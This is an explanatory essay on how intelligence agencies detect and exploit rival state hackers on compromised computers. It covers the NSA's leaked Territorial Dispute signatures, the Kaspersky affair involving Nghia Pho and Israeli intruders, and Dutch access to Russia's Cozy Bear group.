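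An agency could also publish a description of the hackers' malware so that security companies can detect it. This would help victims the agency doesn't know about, and it needn't reveal whose mail the agency has been reading. In The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018), Boldizsár Bencsáth of CrySyS Lab in Hungary asks whether the NSA should have done this with some of its discoveries. In 2011 the NSA may have been tracking tools used by Dark Hotel, a group that researchers believe to be South Korean, about three years before the wider security community found them. If the NSA had published, it would probably have seen less of the group's activity afterward, since hackers tend to replace tools that antivirus software has begun to catch.

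## Territorial Dispute: the NSA's signatures for detecting rival hackers

The evidence that the NSA may have known about Dark Hotel so early comes from the agency's own software. In April 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a batch of stolen NSA files under the name "Lost in Translation". Most experts examined the exploits first, but a team from CrySyS Lab, at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, and the Hungarian security firm Ukatemi studied a set of scripts called Territorial Dispute, or TeDi. NSA hackers ran these scripts on a computer they had broken into to find out whether anyone else was in it.

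The files seem to date from 2013. By then TeDi had 45 numbered signatures, Sig1 to Sig45, and The Intercept reported that the NSA was tracking at least 45 state operations. Researchers call groups that run such operations advanced persistent threats, or APTs. Kaspersky counted 44 groups in its own analysis, according to Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Analysis Shines Light on DarkUniverse APT Group*. The number of foreign services behind the list is probably a good deal smaller than 45, though. The team wrote a new signature whenever somebody found something that looked like an APT, so a few entries may be mistakes and two may cover the same group. Some of the signatures detect American tools.

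### How the scripts work

Each signature is a short list of traces that a known piece of malware leaves, such as a file name or an entry in the Windows registry, where the operating system keeps its settings. The script checks the computer for each trace and reports any match.

Security researchers often collect dozens or hundreds of traces for one group. TeDi usually had two to five, and sometimes only one. An intelligence official told The Intercept that a few well-chosen signs are enough to identify a group. The CrySyS researchers suspected that the NSA kept the number small for secrecy, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices*. With only a few traces, an operator learns little about the attack, and others have less to misuse. Both explanations could be true. The numbered names suggest secrecy, since an operator who saw "Sig8" would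 not have known what it meant.

*King of the Hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2019) points out several weaknesses in this approach. The scripts can find only malware that the NSA already knows. They also produce false alarms, because malware often borrows the names of ordinary Windows files. Anyone who steals the scripts learns which rivals the NSA has noticed and what gave them away, so those rivals can change their tools.

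Implants used by Canada's CSE gathered information about the infected computer and sent it to CSE, where a system called REPLICANT FARM compared it with what the agency knew about each hacking group. Someone who captured an implant would not have found that knowledge inside it. Another option is to watch how programs behave, which can reveal malware that nobody has seen before. But this takes complicated software deep in the operating system, which can make the computer unstable and so attract attention. Guerrero-Saade thinks this is why neither the NSA nor CSE seems to have tried it.

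### Matching signatures to known hackers

CrySyS is a small laboratory, but it had found the spying program Duqu in 2011 and published a detailed analysis of another, Flame, in May 2012, as Bencsáth notes in *Kusza szálak*. For TeDi, his team searched Google for the traces and compared them with its own collection of about 150 terabytes of malware, which turned up thousands of samples. If researchers had already tied a matching sample to a known group, that group became a candidate for the signature. The matches included groups linked to Russia, China, France, Israel, South Korea and the United States.

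The team was sure of only a handful and had plausible guesses for many others. With so few traces to compare, a match could easily be a coincidence.

The numbering also helped date the signatures, because the NSA team added them in order and those next to a signature of known date must be a little older or younger. A former intelligence official told The Intercept that the team wrote the Stuxnet signature, Sig8, in 2010, and the CrySyS researchers think the NSA may have been tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools, Sig25, in 2011. If both are right, the signatures between them date from 2010 or 2011. The list began in 2007, so the team wrote about eight signatures in its first three years and 37 in the next three.

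This method dates the entry, not the hackers' first attack. Dark Hotel, for example, had probably been active since 2007. The dates would be wrong if the NSA reused old numbers, or if CrySyS misidentified one of the entries it was counting from.

### Agent.btz, Stuxnet, Flame and Dark Hotel

CrySyS matched **Sig1**, the first signature on the NSA's list, to Agent.btz, a worm that got into the Pentagon's classified network. It probably arrived on a USB stick that a soldier had picked up at an internet café in Afghanistan. Investigators have attributed the worm to Russia.

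**Sig8** looks for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and that researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. The former official said that Stuxnet had begun to spread out of control and that "there were cleanup efforts," so the NSA was apparently looking for stray copies.

**Sig16** is one of the better-supported matches. CrySyS thought it was Flame, a large spying toolkit that Kaspersky discovered in 2012 and researchers believe is Israeli. A former official also told The Intercept that Sig16 was an Israeli group. Israel is a close American partner but isn't in the Five Eyes.

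**Sig25** is Dark Hotel, which spied on business executives, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, mostly in North Korea, Japan and India. Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* (2014) describes how it infected targets' computers through the networks of hotels and business centres. The group also attacked the American defence industry. The Intercept says the group is "believed to be from South Korea", but that Kaspersky's researchers found only signs that it might be. SecurityWeek includes South Korea among the countries linked to the groups on the list, but doesn't discuss the evidence.

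If Dark Hotel is South Korean, it may have been part of the hacking programme from which the NSA was stealing North Korean material. Its targets fit that programme, and the NSA employee who described the theft had complained that the South Koreans were starting to target Americans. However, no published document connects Dark Hotel to the programme.

### Why the NSA wanted to know who else was there

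Anonymous intelligence sources told The Intercept that the NSA set up the TeDi team after hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defence contractors in 2007. The NSA wanted to detect such thefts as they happened rather than years later. The leaked scripts don't fit this purpose very well, because they run on computers the NSA has hacked, and those shouldn't include an American contractor's. The scripts might still have helped if the same malware turned up abroad before it reached the United States.

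The scripts fit the team's later work better. A capable rival already on a computer can copy the tools that NSA operators put there or watch how they use them. A careless rival may attract investigators, who could also find the NSA's implant. Operators who knew who was on the machine could decide whether to leave or continue more carefully.

The "Magnet of Threats", the Middle Eastern computer that carried six groups' implants, shows how crowded a valuable machine can get. Kaspersky discovered the groups in March 2014, at a research institute:

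| Tools found | Whose researchers think they were |
|---|---|
| Equation Group | The NSA |
| Regin | Britain |
| Flame | Israel |
| Animal Farm | France |
| Careto | A Spanish-speaking state |
| Turla | A Russian-speaking group |

If these attributions are right, at least four of the six came from the United States and friendly countries. The case shows that friendly services could end up on the same target. We can't judge from one computer how often this happens, and this one is famous because it was extreme.

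Services try to avoid this through deconfliction, which means coordinating operations so that they don't get in each other's way. Guerrero-Saade explains that this is harder with hacking than with aircraft, because a mid-air collision is obvious, while two implants can share a computer for years without either owner noticing. Any target lists that allies exchanged would be incomplete, because no well-run service will tell even a close partner everything it is collecting. Dividing the work by region doesn't solve the problem either, because a target in Syria may travel to a country that another service covers. Checking the computer itself for other tools avoids some of these problems. Consistent with this use, the NSA's list of signatures includes tools that seem to be the agency's own, such as EXPANDINGPULLEY and DANDERSPRITZ.

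Finding rivals on a computer could also help the NSA in regions it didn't know well, because their presence suggested that the computer was a worthwhile target.

### What the operators were told

The leak included a text file called drv_list.txt alongside the numbered signatures. It lists drivers, programs that run deep inside the operating system and normally control hardware. Malware can disguise itself as a driver to hide from antivirus software. Each entry comes with advice for the operator.

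The most common advice was "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK", which told operators to give up access they already had because the NSA didn't recognise a file. Guerrero-Saade notes that some of these files were ordinary programs for burning CDs or opening disc images. The NSA was therefore abandoning some targets unnecessarily, but he thinks this caution helped the Equation Group stay hidden for nearly two decades.

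Other files were marked as dangerous malware or as a "FRIENDLY TOOL", and the operator was supposed to get help quickly with either. The advice makes sense for a friendly tool because the operator wasn't allowed to know whose it was, so somebody with more clearance had to decide whether the NSA should stay on the machine, leave, or talk to the tool's owner. A former official told The Intercept that operators had to run the scripts but "don't know what any of the things are".

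The published instructions don't include any steps for copying a rival's stolen files or taking over its implant. The Intercept reports that the NSA also scanned for foreign hackers because it wanted to see what they were stealing and how, so a match could have been the start of a fourth-party operation. But the scripts are evidence only that the NSA looked for other hackers and was careful around them, and they don't show how many of the 45 it stole from, if any.

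### Later identifications

CrySyS published its results in March 2018, partly in the hope that others would identify more of the entries, and some have since done so.

That year Kaspersky found the malware behind the 27th signature and named it DarkUniverse. The hackers wrote a separate email for each victim, with an infected document attached, and collected the stolen files through accounts at an online storage service. Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* reports that they were active from 2009 to 2017. Kaspersky found about 20 victims, both civilian and military, in countries including Syria, Iran, Russia and Ethiopia, and assumed there were many more. It linked the group, with medium confidence, to ItaDuke, a set of hackers known since 2013, because of similarities in the code. Several of the malware's commands are Spanish words, such as PANTALLA ("screen"), but the report doesn't identify the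 country responsible.

Later work corrected a mistake about Sig37. CrySyS had found one of the file names, godown.dll, in a listing on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and concluded that the signature referred to Iron Tiger, a group linked to China. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* reports that Guerrero-Saade examined the file behind that listing and found a copy of a computer's memory containing an installer for McAfee's antivirus software, unrelated to the hackers. The real godown.dll belonged to a group that nobody had publicly described, which he named Nazar.

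Nazar's files contained traces of Farsi, and its victims all seemed to be Iranian, so the hackers may have been Iranians spying on other Iranians. Guerrero-Saade warned that this needed more investigation, since anyone can put Farsi in a file. If he is right, though, a few wrong bytes on a website had shifted suspicion from Iran to China. Other researchers were also studying the group by May 2020, when Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) came out.

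The strangest entry, in the driver list, pairs the name "fast16" with the advice "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) finally explained what the driver was. The researchers were looking for early malware with a built-in scripting language when they found svcmgmt.exe, a program from 2005. Its programmers had left in it the location of a file named fast16 on their own computer. This led the researchers to the driver, which tampered with other programs as the computer loaded them. One of its changes made precise calculations slightly wrong.

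The program could also copy itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine might get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS found that the driver's patterns best matched three engineering and simulation packages. Public reports on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research mention one of these, LS-DYNA. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May on a further analysis, which concluded that fast16 had tampered with simulations of nuclear weapons.

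One of the researchers told the podcast What's Up with Tech? that he found fast16 while working through the TeDi names, but that it took another six or seven years to understand its importance. SentinelLABS doesn't say who made it. The advice to "carry on" suggests that the NSA knew what the driver was and wasn't worried about it, which would make sense if it belonged to the United States or an ally. But this is an inference from a joke in a text file, and the link between the list and the malware is based on an unusual name.

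Other entries remain unexplained. Bencsáth thought Sig32 might be an unknown APT, because the only lead he could find was an antivirus company's description of some malware from 2010, with nothing to connect it to a state.

### Should the NSA have published what it knew?

The later identifications show roughly how far ahead of everyone else the NSA was, if the matches are right and the files are from 2013.

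| Operation | NSA had a signature by | Outsiders found it in |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (Sig8) | 2010 | 2010 |
| Flame (Sig16) | 2010 or 2011 | 2012 |
| Dark Hotel (Sig25) | 2011 | 2014 |
| DarkUniverse (Sig27) | 2013 at the latest | 2018 |
| Nazar (Sig37) | 2013 at the latest | 2020 |

The leak itself led researchers to DarkUniverse and Nazar, so without it they might still be unknown.

Bencsáth's question about publication is hardest for the NSA to answer in the case of Dark Hotel. In the meantime, executives and officials kept using hotel networks where the group was waiting to hack them, and some of its targets were American defence companies.

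But if publishing the signatures led the hackers to replace their tools, TeDi would miss them too, and an NSA operator might put valuable tools on a computer without realising that a rival was there. If the NSA was stealing from Dark Hotel, a public warning might also have deprived it of some intelligence on North Korea. And it could never have published the whole list, because that would have exposed Stuxnet and other friendly tools.

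A bare list of names might not have helped much anyway. After the Shadow Brokers published all 45 signatures, specialists took months or years to work out what some of them meant. Somebody had uploaded svcmgmt.exe to VirusTotal nearly a decade before SentinelLABS explained it, and almost none of the site's antivirus programs flag it even now. A useful warning often has to include samples and some explanation, which would reveal more about what the NSA knows and perhaps how it found out.

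DarkUniverse is the closest thing to a test of how publishing a hacking operation's traces affects it. Its traces became public in April 2017, and its known activity ended that year. Kaspersky thinks the leak may have been the reason, although the hackers may have moved on to newer methods. If the leak was the reason, a handful of published traces ended an operation that had run for eight years. That would have been good for the victims, and the NSA could have brought it about at least four years earlier. But it would also confirm the agency's fear that publication would force it to find the same hackers again.

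The NSA could instead have passed the traces privately to the companies most at risk. The traces would have reached everyone else more slowly, but the hackers would have been less likely to find out. This would have suited Dark Hotel particularly well, since the NSA had created the TeDi team because of thefts from defence contractors. The NSA may have given such warnings, but a set of scripts would not record them.

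## The Israeli intrusion into Kaspersky and the NSA tools reported in Russian hands

Antivirus companies also keep signatures for state hackers' malware. In 2014 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab was looking for the NSA's malware, and that autumn its signatures matched files on a home computer in the Baltimore area. Kaspersky's software sent copies of some of these files back to the company. American officials later told reporters that Russian intelligence had obtained NSA material through this software, and that Israeli hackers inside Kaspersky's network had discovered this and warned the NSA.

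If the officials are right, the NSA was the original owner, Russia was the first thief and Israel was the collector, although what Israel mainly gained was knowledge of the theft. Some parts of the story have much better evidence than others:

| Claim | Who supports it publicly | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An NSA employee kept classified material at home | The employee, who pleaded guilty | Very strong |
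| Kaspersky's software copied NSA files from a home computer | Kaspersky and anonymous officials | Strong |
| The computer was that employee's | A newspaper report; the place, dates and job fit | Fairly strong |
| Israeli hackers were in Kaspersky's network | Kaspersky found intruders; anonymous officials named Israel | Very strong for the intrusion, fairly strong for Israel |
| Israel told the NSA what it had seen | Anonymous officials, in two newspapers | Moderate |
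| Russian intelligence obtained the files | Anonymous officials, who leave the route unclear | Weak to moderate |

### The employee who took his work home

Nghia Hoang Pho began writing software for TAO, the NSA's hacking division, in 2006. From 2010 until March 2015 he took home papers and digital files, many of them marked top secret, and kept them around his house in Ellicott City, Maryland. These dates come from the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Nghia Hoang Pho* (2017), the charge to which he pleaded guilty. The authorities seized the material in March 2015.

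The Justice Department (2017) offered Pho a plea agreement, with a sealed supplement, on 11 October 2017. According to the agreement, he could have faced several counts. He pleaded guilty on 1 December to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information. Prosecutors asked for eight years in prison. In September 2018 the judge sentenced him to 66 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

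AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018) reported that Pho told the court he had wanted to work from home to earn a promotion before he retired. He blamed his annual performance reviews in particular. Prosecutors replied that nobody needs five years of classified files to write an annual review, and that some of the files had nothing to do with his job. emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), a post on a national security blog, quotes both sides and finds Pho's explanation hard to believe.

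The court record shows that Pho kept the files, but not that anyone stole them from him. The charge doesn't mention Kaspersky, Russia or Israel. The strongest public statement about the damage is a letter to the judge from NSA director Michael Rogers (2018), who wrote that Pho had left a huge volume of collection tools on devices connected to the internet, forcing the agency to abandon "certain important initiatives". But Rogers added that the government must often treat secret material as compromised once it has lost control of it, so the NSA could have abandoned those initiatives without knowing whether a foreign service had the files. A prosecutor at the sentencing called the effect "devastating", but the hearing revealed little about where the material had gone.

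According to *Elite US government hacker charged with taking secret information* (2017), the New York Times reported that Pho's computer was the one from which Russian hackers had taken NSA files through Kaspersky's software. Other details are consistent with that report. Kaspersky traced the computer in its own records to an internet address in the Baltimore area, near Ellicott City, and judged from the files that the user helped develop the NSA's malware. The copying also happened while Pho was taking work home.

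It is less clear whether Pho was also a source of the files the Shadow Brokers published. According to emptywheel, he is presumed to have been one of several sources, but the Times saw no apparent connection between the Kaspersky breach and that leak.

### How antivirus software can search for secrets

An antivirus program can read every file on a computer, because any of them could contain malware. The company that makes it writes a signature and sends it to customers' computers, where the program compares files with it. When a file matches, the program sends the company a report and may also upload a copy for an analyst to study. The customer in the 2014 case had automatic uploading turned on. The company stores uploaded copies with samples from its other customers.

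Some signatures are "silent", meaning they report matches to the company without alerting the customer. Companies use them to test new signatures without bothering people with false alarms. In September 2014 one of Kaspersky's silent signatures for NSA malware produced 1,472,919 matches, according to Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* (Equation is the company's name for the NSA's hackers). Most of these were presumably false alarms.

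The same method could search for documents. Two industry officials told The Washington Post, in an article the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Israel tipped off the NSA*, that someone could write a silent signature for keywords or acronyms found in classified papers. A malware signature can also collect documents by accident, because the software may upload a whole compressed archive if one file in it is infected.

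A foreign service could exploit this system by persuading or pressuring an employee to add a signature, or by planting an agent to do it. Without help from anyone at the company, it could break into the company's storage or intercept the files on their way there. It could also read only the alerts to learn which computers were worth hacking.

Kaspersky says one group of employees writes signatures and another has to approve them. It also says competitors and researchers regularly analyze its released signatures and would have noticed a suspicious one. These safeguards make it riskier to plant a signature, but they don't protect the storage or the alerts.

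Rob Joyce, who ran TAO while Pho was taking files home, called Kaspersky "a rootkit you run on a computer", meaning hidden software with access to everything. He conceded that other antivirus products could be misused in the same way, but objected to Kaspersky being subject to Russian law and the FSB, Russia's security service. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News, reports that the NSA doesn't let its analysts use Kaspersky's software at the agency, largely because the NSA has exploited antivirus software in its own hacking.

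### Two reports of what Israel saw

The Times and the Post published their articles on 10 October 2017. Both relied on anonymous sources, but they described different discoveries.

In the New York Times account, Israeli intelligence officers watched in real time as hackers working for the Russian government used Kaspersky's access to search computers in many countries for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The hackers sent whatever they found back to Russian intelligence systems. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. The newspaper's sources didn't know whether anyone at Kaspersky had helped the hackers.

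In the Washington Post version, Israeli hackers found NSA tools on Kaspersky's network in 2015 and told the NSA, but they didn't see the Russian hackers. The NSA investigated and concluded that the Russian government had the tools, though the article doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion. The agency eventually narrowed its search for the leak to a TAO employee who used Kaspersky software at home.

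Both accounts could be true, since the Israelis may have seen both the searches and the tools. But the discovery the Post reported would mean little without the NSA's inquiry. Kaspersky had found infections by the NSA's hackers in more than 40 countries, so its network would have contained plenty of NSA malware anyway. The Israelis would have had reason for alarm only if they saw something the NSA hadn't left on its victims' machines, such as source code or an unfinished tool. Kaspersky later admitted collecting both.

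The Wall Street Journal had given a third version on 5 October. According to Kaspersky's summary of that article, hackers saw which files the antivirus software had detected, then targeted the computer and stole a large amount of data from it. In that version, most of the stolen files would never have passed through Kaspersky.

### Duqu 2.0

The intrusion itself is well documented because Kaspersky found it. Early in 2015, the company was testing a prototype product for detecting advanced hackers when it noticed signs of an attack on its own network. Kaspersky Lab's *Duqu is back* (2015) attributed the attack to the group behind Duqu, the spying program that CrySyS had found in 2011, and named the new malware Duqu 2.0.

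The hackers had used a zero-day exploit against the core of Windows, and possibly two more. Kaspersky concluded that they mainly wanted to spy on its technology, research and internal workings. According to the Times, they had been inside for months, stealing passwords, taking screenshots and copying emails and documents. They seemed particularly interested in Kaspersky's research on the NSA's hackers and on Regin, the malware linked to Britain.

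Kaspersky didn't name the country responsible, but the choice of other targets pointed to Israel. Kaspersky found Duqu 2.0 infections linked to venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme, from which Israel was excluded, and a similar attack linked to an event marking the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz. Some targets were in the United States, which suggested that Israel was working without its American partner. Many researchers therefore already suspected Israel when officials named it to newspapers in 2017.

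### Kaspersky's account

Kaspersky published its first findings on 25 October 2017 in *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* (2017), and a much fuller report in November. The company found no incident in 2015, but it did find one in 2014 that resembled the newspapers' story. Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017) reported that the company assumed the 2014 incident was connected to the one in the newspapers.

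Kaspersky's first recorded detection was on 11 September 2014, when its software recognised NSA malware on one or more removable drives plugged into the computer. Over about two months, the software detected 37 different files. Some were new to Kaspersky, and some were "debug" versions, which programmers use for testing.

On 4 October, at 23:38 local time, the user ran an installer for a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. It contained Mokes, a backdoor that could have given strangers access to the computer. Kaspersky's software recognised Mokes and would have stopped it, so the company concluded that the user must have turned the antivirus off, but couldn't tell for how long. After turning the antivirus back on, the user scanned the computer several times, and the scans found more NSA malware, including a compressed archive that the software uploaded.

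An analyst opened the archive and found malware, what appeared to be its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst reported this to Eugene Kaspersky, the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it gave the archive to nobody and kept only the malware programs. It also introduced a rule that analysts must delete any classified material they collect by accident. The last detection on the computer was on 17 November 2014.

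Kaspersky Lab's October statement mentioned the source code but not the four documents or the new rule. The company added these details in a later version, *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incidents*, which it last updated on 16 November.

Kaspersky suggested that if the Russians had the files, they could have taken them directly from the computer, which was infected with malware called Mokes. Mokes had been sold on Russian criminal forums since 2011, and in autumn 2014 its command-and-control servers were registered to somebody using a Chinese name. Kaspersky's software also raised 121 alerts for other malware on the computer. Costin Raiu, one of the two Kaspersky researchers whose study defines fourth-party collection, called the computer's condition "a huge disaster".

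The company found no sign of any intruder in its network except Duqu 2.0. It also denied ever writing a signature that searched for markings such as "top secret".

### How well the accounts hold up

Kaspersky's admission that it had the files is the most reliable part of its account, because it was bound to help the company's critics. Its claims about what happened afterwards are harder to accept without other evidence, because they rest on the company's own records, which it offered to show to an independent party.

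emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot-and-Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017) notes that the November report leaves out when Kaspersky deleted the archive and whether it did so only after finding the Israelis. Kaspersky also wouldn't tell the journalist Kim Zetter when it had introduced the new rule. If it deleted the archive in late 2014, Israeli hackers searching its systems in 2015 could have found only the programs it kept, unless they had copied the archive earlier. Keeping the archive into 2015 would have given anyone with access to the company's storage more time to copy it.

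Kaspersky also reported no indication that the files had left its network. But Duqu 2.0 went unnoticed for months, and its operators were copying documents during at least part of that time, so the lack of any indication is weak evidence that the files stayed there. A Russian service might have left even fewer traces, because it could have used an employee's normal access or the FSB's legal powers instead of breaking in.

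The Post describes one such legal route. Kaspersky's data passed through Russian internet providers, which are subject to a state surveillance system called SORM. The company encrypts this data and says it doesn't decrypt it for the government. Andrei Soldatov, who writes about Russian surveillance, doubted that encryption would keep the FSB out, because companies that handle encryption need an FSB licence. In September 2017 the US National Intelligence Council concluded that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. This makes the officials' story more plausible, but it concerns what the FSB could reach and doesn't establish whether it took Pho's files.

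Kaspersky offered an innocent explanation for the screenshots that Israel reportedly gave the NSA. In 2015 one of its analysts wrote a signature for TeamSpy, malware that stole files with words such as "secret" in their names. The signature contained the same words, so a spy watching the analyst's screen might have thought that Kaspersky was hunting for secrets. Programmers also sometimes leave project code names in their malware, as they did with fast16, so a researcher looking for NSA malware might search for the same words as a Russian spy. Neither explanation accounts for the Times's claim that the results went to Russian intelligence systems, but the evidence for that claim remains secret.

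The United States also seems to have tested the software. A passage from The Wall Street Journal, which a reader posted under Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017), describes officials setting up computers to see whether Kaspersky's software would react to classified material. The results persuaded them that someone was using it to find such material. Kaspersky apparently noticed something similar after it published its research on the NSA's hackers in February 2015, when several computers loaded with NSA malware appeared in the same range of internet addresses as the first computer. The company took them for "honeypots", or bait. It says that its software collected no unusual documents from them and handled the detections in the normal way. The two sides may be describing the same experiment and disagreeing about the result, but neither has published enough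 to settle it.

Mokes remains a possible route, but there is no evidence that anyone used it to take the NSA's files. Whoever controlled the backdoor would have needed to notice what was on the computer while the antivirus was off, and then the files would have had to reach the Russian state. emptywheel also finds it suspicious that a professional malware developer would turn off his antivirus, install pirated software full of malware, and then turn the antivirus back on to see what had happened.

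The officials' accounts have problems too. The Journal called the employee a contractor and put the discovery of the breach in spring 2016, but Pho worked directly for the NSA and the authorities had seized his files a year earlier. The Post's source thought he took the tools home "to complete the mission", which isn't what Pho told the judge. And if Pho was the employee in the Post's story, Israel's warning and the NSA's hunt for the leak must both have happened in the first ten weeks of 2015, unless the NSA was already investigating him. These problems don't disprove the main claim, but they suggest that some of the sources knew the case second-hand or were simplifying it.

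The dates also count against the suggestion in emptywheel's *On the Kaspersky Hack* (2017) that the FSB may have found the NSA's files while helping Kaspersky respond to Duqu 2.0. If Israel's warning led the NSA to Pho, the Russians already had the files by March 2015, which was probably too early for them to have found the files that way. The same post suggests that Russia might instead have been stealing from the Israeli operation, which would have made Israel both a collector and a victim, but no published evidence supports this.

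The public evidence shows that a Russian company had the NSA's files and that another state's hackers were inside its network at around the same time. Russian intelligence quite plausibly had the files too, but nobody has shown publicly how it got them. If it never got them, Israel had only broken into a company that held other people's data, and the case wouldn't be fourth-party collection.

### The American bans

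On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products and remove them within 90 days. It publicly cited the risk that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access, "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky", so the order didn't depend on proving that the company had helped anyone. According to the Times, the order was based largely on intelligence from Israel's intrusion.

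The order came more than two years after Israel's warning. For at least the last two of those years, the FBI was warning large companies, including energy companies, about the risks of using Kaspersky. Some officials thought the order was long overdue. The government hasn't explained the delay, but a public ban leads people to ask about the evidence, and the best evidence came from an ally's secret operation. The private briefings avoided that problem but left the software on government computers.

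In December 2017 Congress banned Kaspersky software across the government in the annual defence law. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the company from selling its software in the United States, and from updating existing customers' software after that September. The reason was again the risk that Russia could influence or direct the company. The Times had reported in October 2017 that $374 million of Kaspersky's $633 million in annual sales came from the United States and Western Europe.

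### What Israel gained and lost

Israel could have kept watching without telling the NSA. Its warning gave the Americans a chance to find the leak and stop using tools that Russia might recognise, much as Britain's warning about the Fellers cables let them change their code. Israel also had to reveal that it was inside Kaspersky and trust the Americans to keep the secret.

The intrusion was a valuable source because Kaspersky's researchers were studying hackers from many countries. Anyone reading their files could learn which operations they had discovered, including Israel's own. Israel presumably lost this access in 2015, when Kaspersky found the intruders. Nothing published indicates that Israel's warning to the NSA led to their discovery.

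Kaspersky's report in June 2015 made the loss worse. It described the malware, so other companies could look for it, and the zero-day exploit stopped being a secret. It also drew attention to the hotels and conference centres where the same hackers had spied on the Iran talks.

Russia may have partly blamed the United States for the intrusion. In July 2015 the FSB summoned CIA officials in Moscow and warned them not to interfere with Kaspersky, according to a CyberScoop report that emptywheel quotes. American officials linked the warning to the FBI's interviews of Kaspersky employees. emptywheel thinks it more likely that Kaspersky had reported the break-in to the FSB, as a Russian company would, and that the FSB was complaining about the break-in.

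Israel had already lost its access when newspapers named it in October 2017, so the publicity probably did less damage than Kaspersky's discovery of the intrusion. But the Times also reported that Israel could watch the searches live and had taken screenshots. If Russian hackers had run those searches, they could now review their work from 2014 and 2015 and assume that Israel, and probably the NSA, had seen it.

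## Dutch access to Cozy Bear during Russian intrusions into US networks

In November 2014 Dutch intelligence warned the Americans about a theft in progress, unlike Israel, which reportedly warned the NSA after one had already happened. Dutch hackers were inside the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian group that had been attacking governments, energy companies and telecoms companies since 2010, and watched it break into the US State Department.

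Huib Modderkolk reported the Dutch access to Cozy Bear in January 2018 in de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, an investigation with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur. Six anonymous American and Dutch sources described the Dutch material to the reporters.

### The room near Red Square

In the summer of 2014, a hacker from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, got into the network of a university building next to Red Square in Moscow. He probably did so before 17 July, when flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine. It isn't clear how much his team knew about whose network it was. De Volkskrant calls the success something of a fluke, but reports that the team had a clue to Cozy Bear's whereabouts and spent weeks preparing. The team belonged to a joint unit of about 300 people that the AIVD runs with the MIVD, the military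 intelligence service.

Cozy Bear worked in a room off a curved hallway, usually with about ten people active. The Dutch hackers also got into a security camera that recorded everyone who went in or out. Staff at the AIVD's headquarters in Zoetermeer compared pictures of them with those of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

The newspaper says in one place that the access lasted "for years" and in another between one and two and a half years, which puts its end between the summer of 2015 and the start of 2017. The wide range suggests that the sources disagreed, didn't know, or didn't want to say. The article doesn't establish how the access ended, noting only that hackers often change their methods and that even a new firewall can shut an intruder out.

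### Twenty-four hours at the State Department

By November 2014 Cozy Bear had the email addresses and passwords of several State Department employees, and it used them to enter the unclassified part of the department's network. The AIVD and MIVD told the NSA's liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague about the intrusion, and the officer alerted other US agencies. The NSA then opened a direct line to Zoetermeer to get the information faster.

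The Dutch told the Americans where the hackers' command-and-control servers were, and the Americans cut the malware's connection to them. The hackers set up another server, and the Americans cut that one off too. This went on for 24 hours. The Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat* excerpts an April 2017 Washington Post article in which current and former US officials describe the same sequence.

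Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, had described the fight a few weeks earlier at an Aspen Institute event as "basically hand-to-hand combat within a network," according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). State hackers usually left when defenders found them, but these stayed and countered the defenders' every move. Defense One dated the incident to late 2015, but an NSA spokesperson corrected the date to 2014 in Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

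Schneier's *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"* quotes a passage of the Post article in which Ledgett said the NSA could see the attackers' tools and tactics. Ledgett didn't name Russia, though other officials did. American newspapers credited the NSA's view of the attackers to a "western ally", which de Volkskrant identified as the Netherlands. The NSA has many hackers of its own, so part of what Ledgett described may have come from them.

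The defenders eventually got the hackers out, but the department had to shut down its email for a weekend to improve its security.

Using live access in this way could easily have ended it, because hackers whose new servers keep getting cut off may suspect that someone is watching them. But Cozy Bear apparently noticed nothing, since the newspaper reported that the Dutch were still in its network the following summer. The hackers may have assumed that the Americans were finding the servers from inside the State Department, where a good defender could have seen the malware's connections. If so, the Dutch were lucky that the Americans used their information there, because Cozy Bear would have found it much harder to explain why the same server addresses were blocked on a network it hadn't yet attacked.

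### What a tap would have missed

A service inside the operators' network can see them preparing an attack, before there is any traffic to the victim for a tap to catch. It can read files after the operators have decrypted them. It can also see a new command-and-control server as soon as the operators connect to it, whereas someone watching a cable first has to recognise a server that nobody has seen before. Because the servers kept changing during the fight, seeing new ones early was probably the most valuable thing the Dutch had.

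How much access the Dutch had to Cozy Bear is uncertain. De Volkskrant says they could trace the hackers' every step, but doesn't describe what was on their screens.

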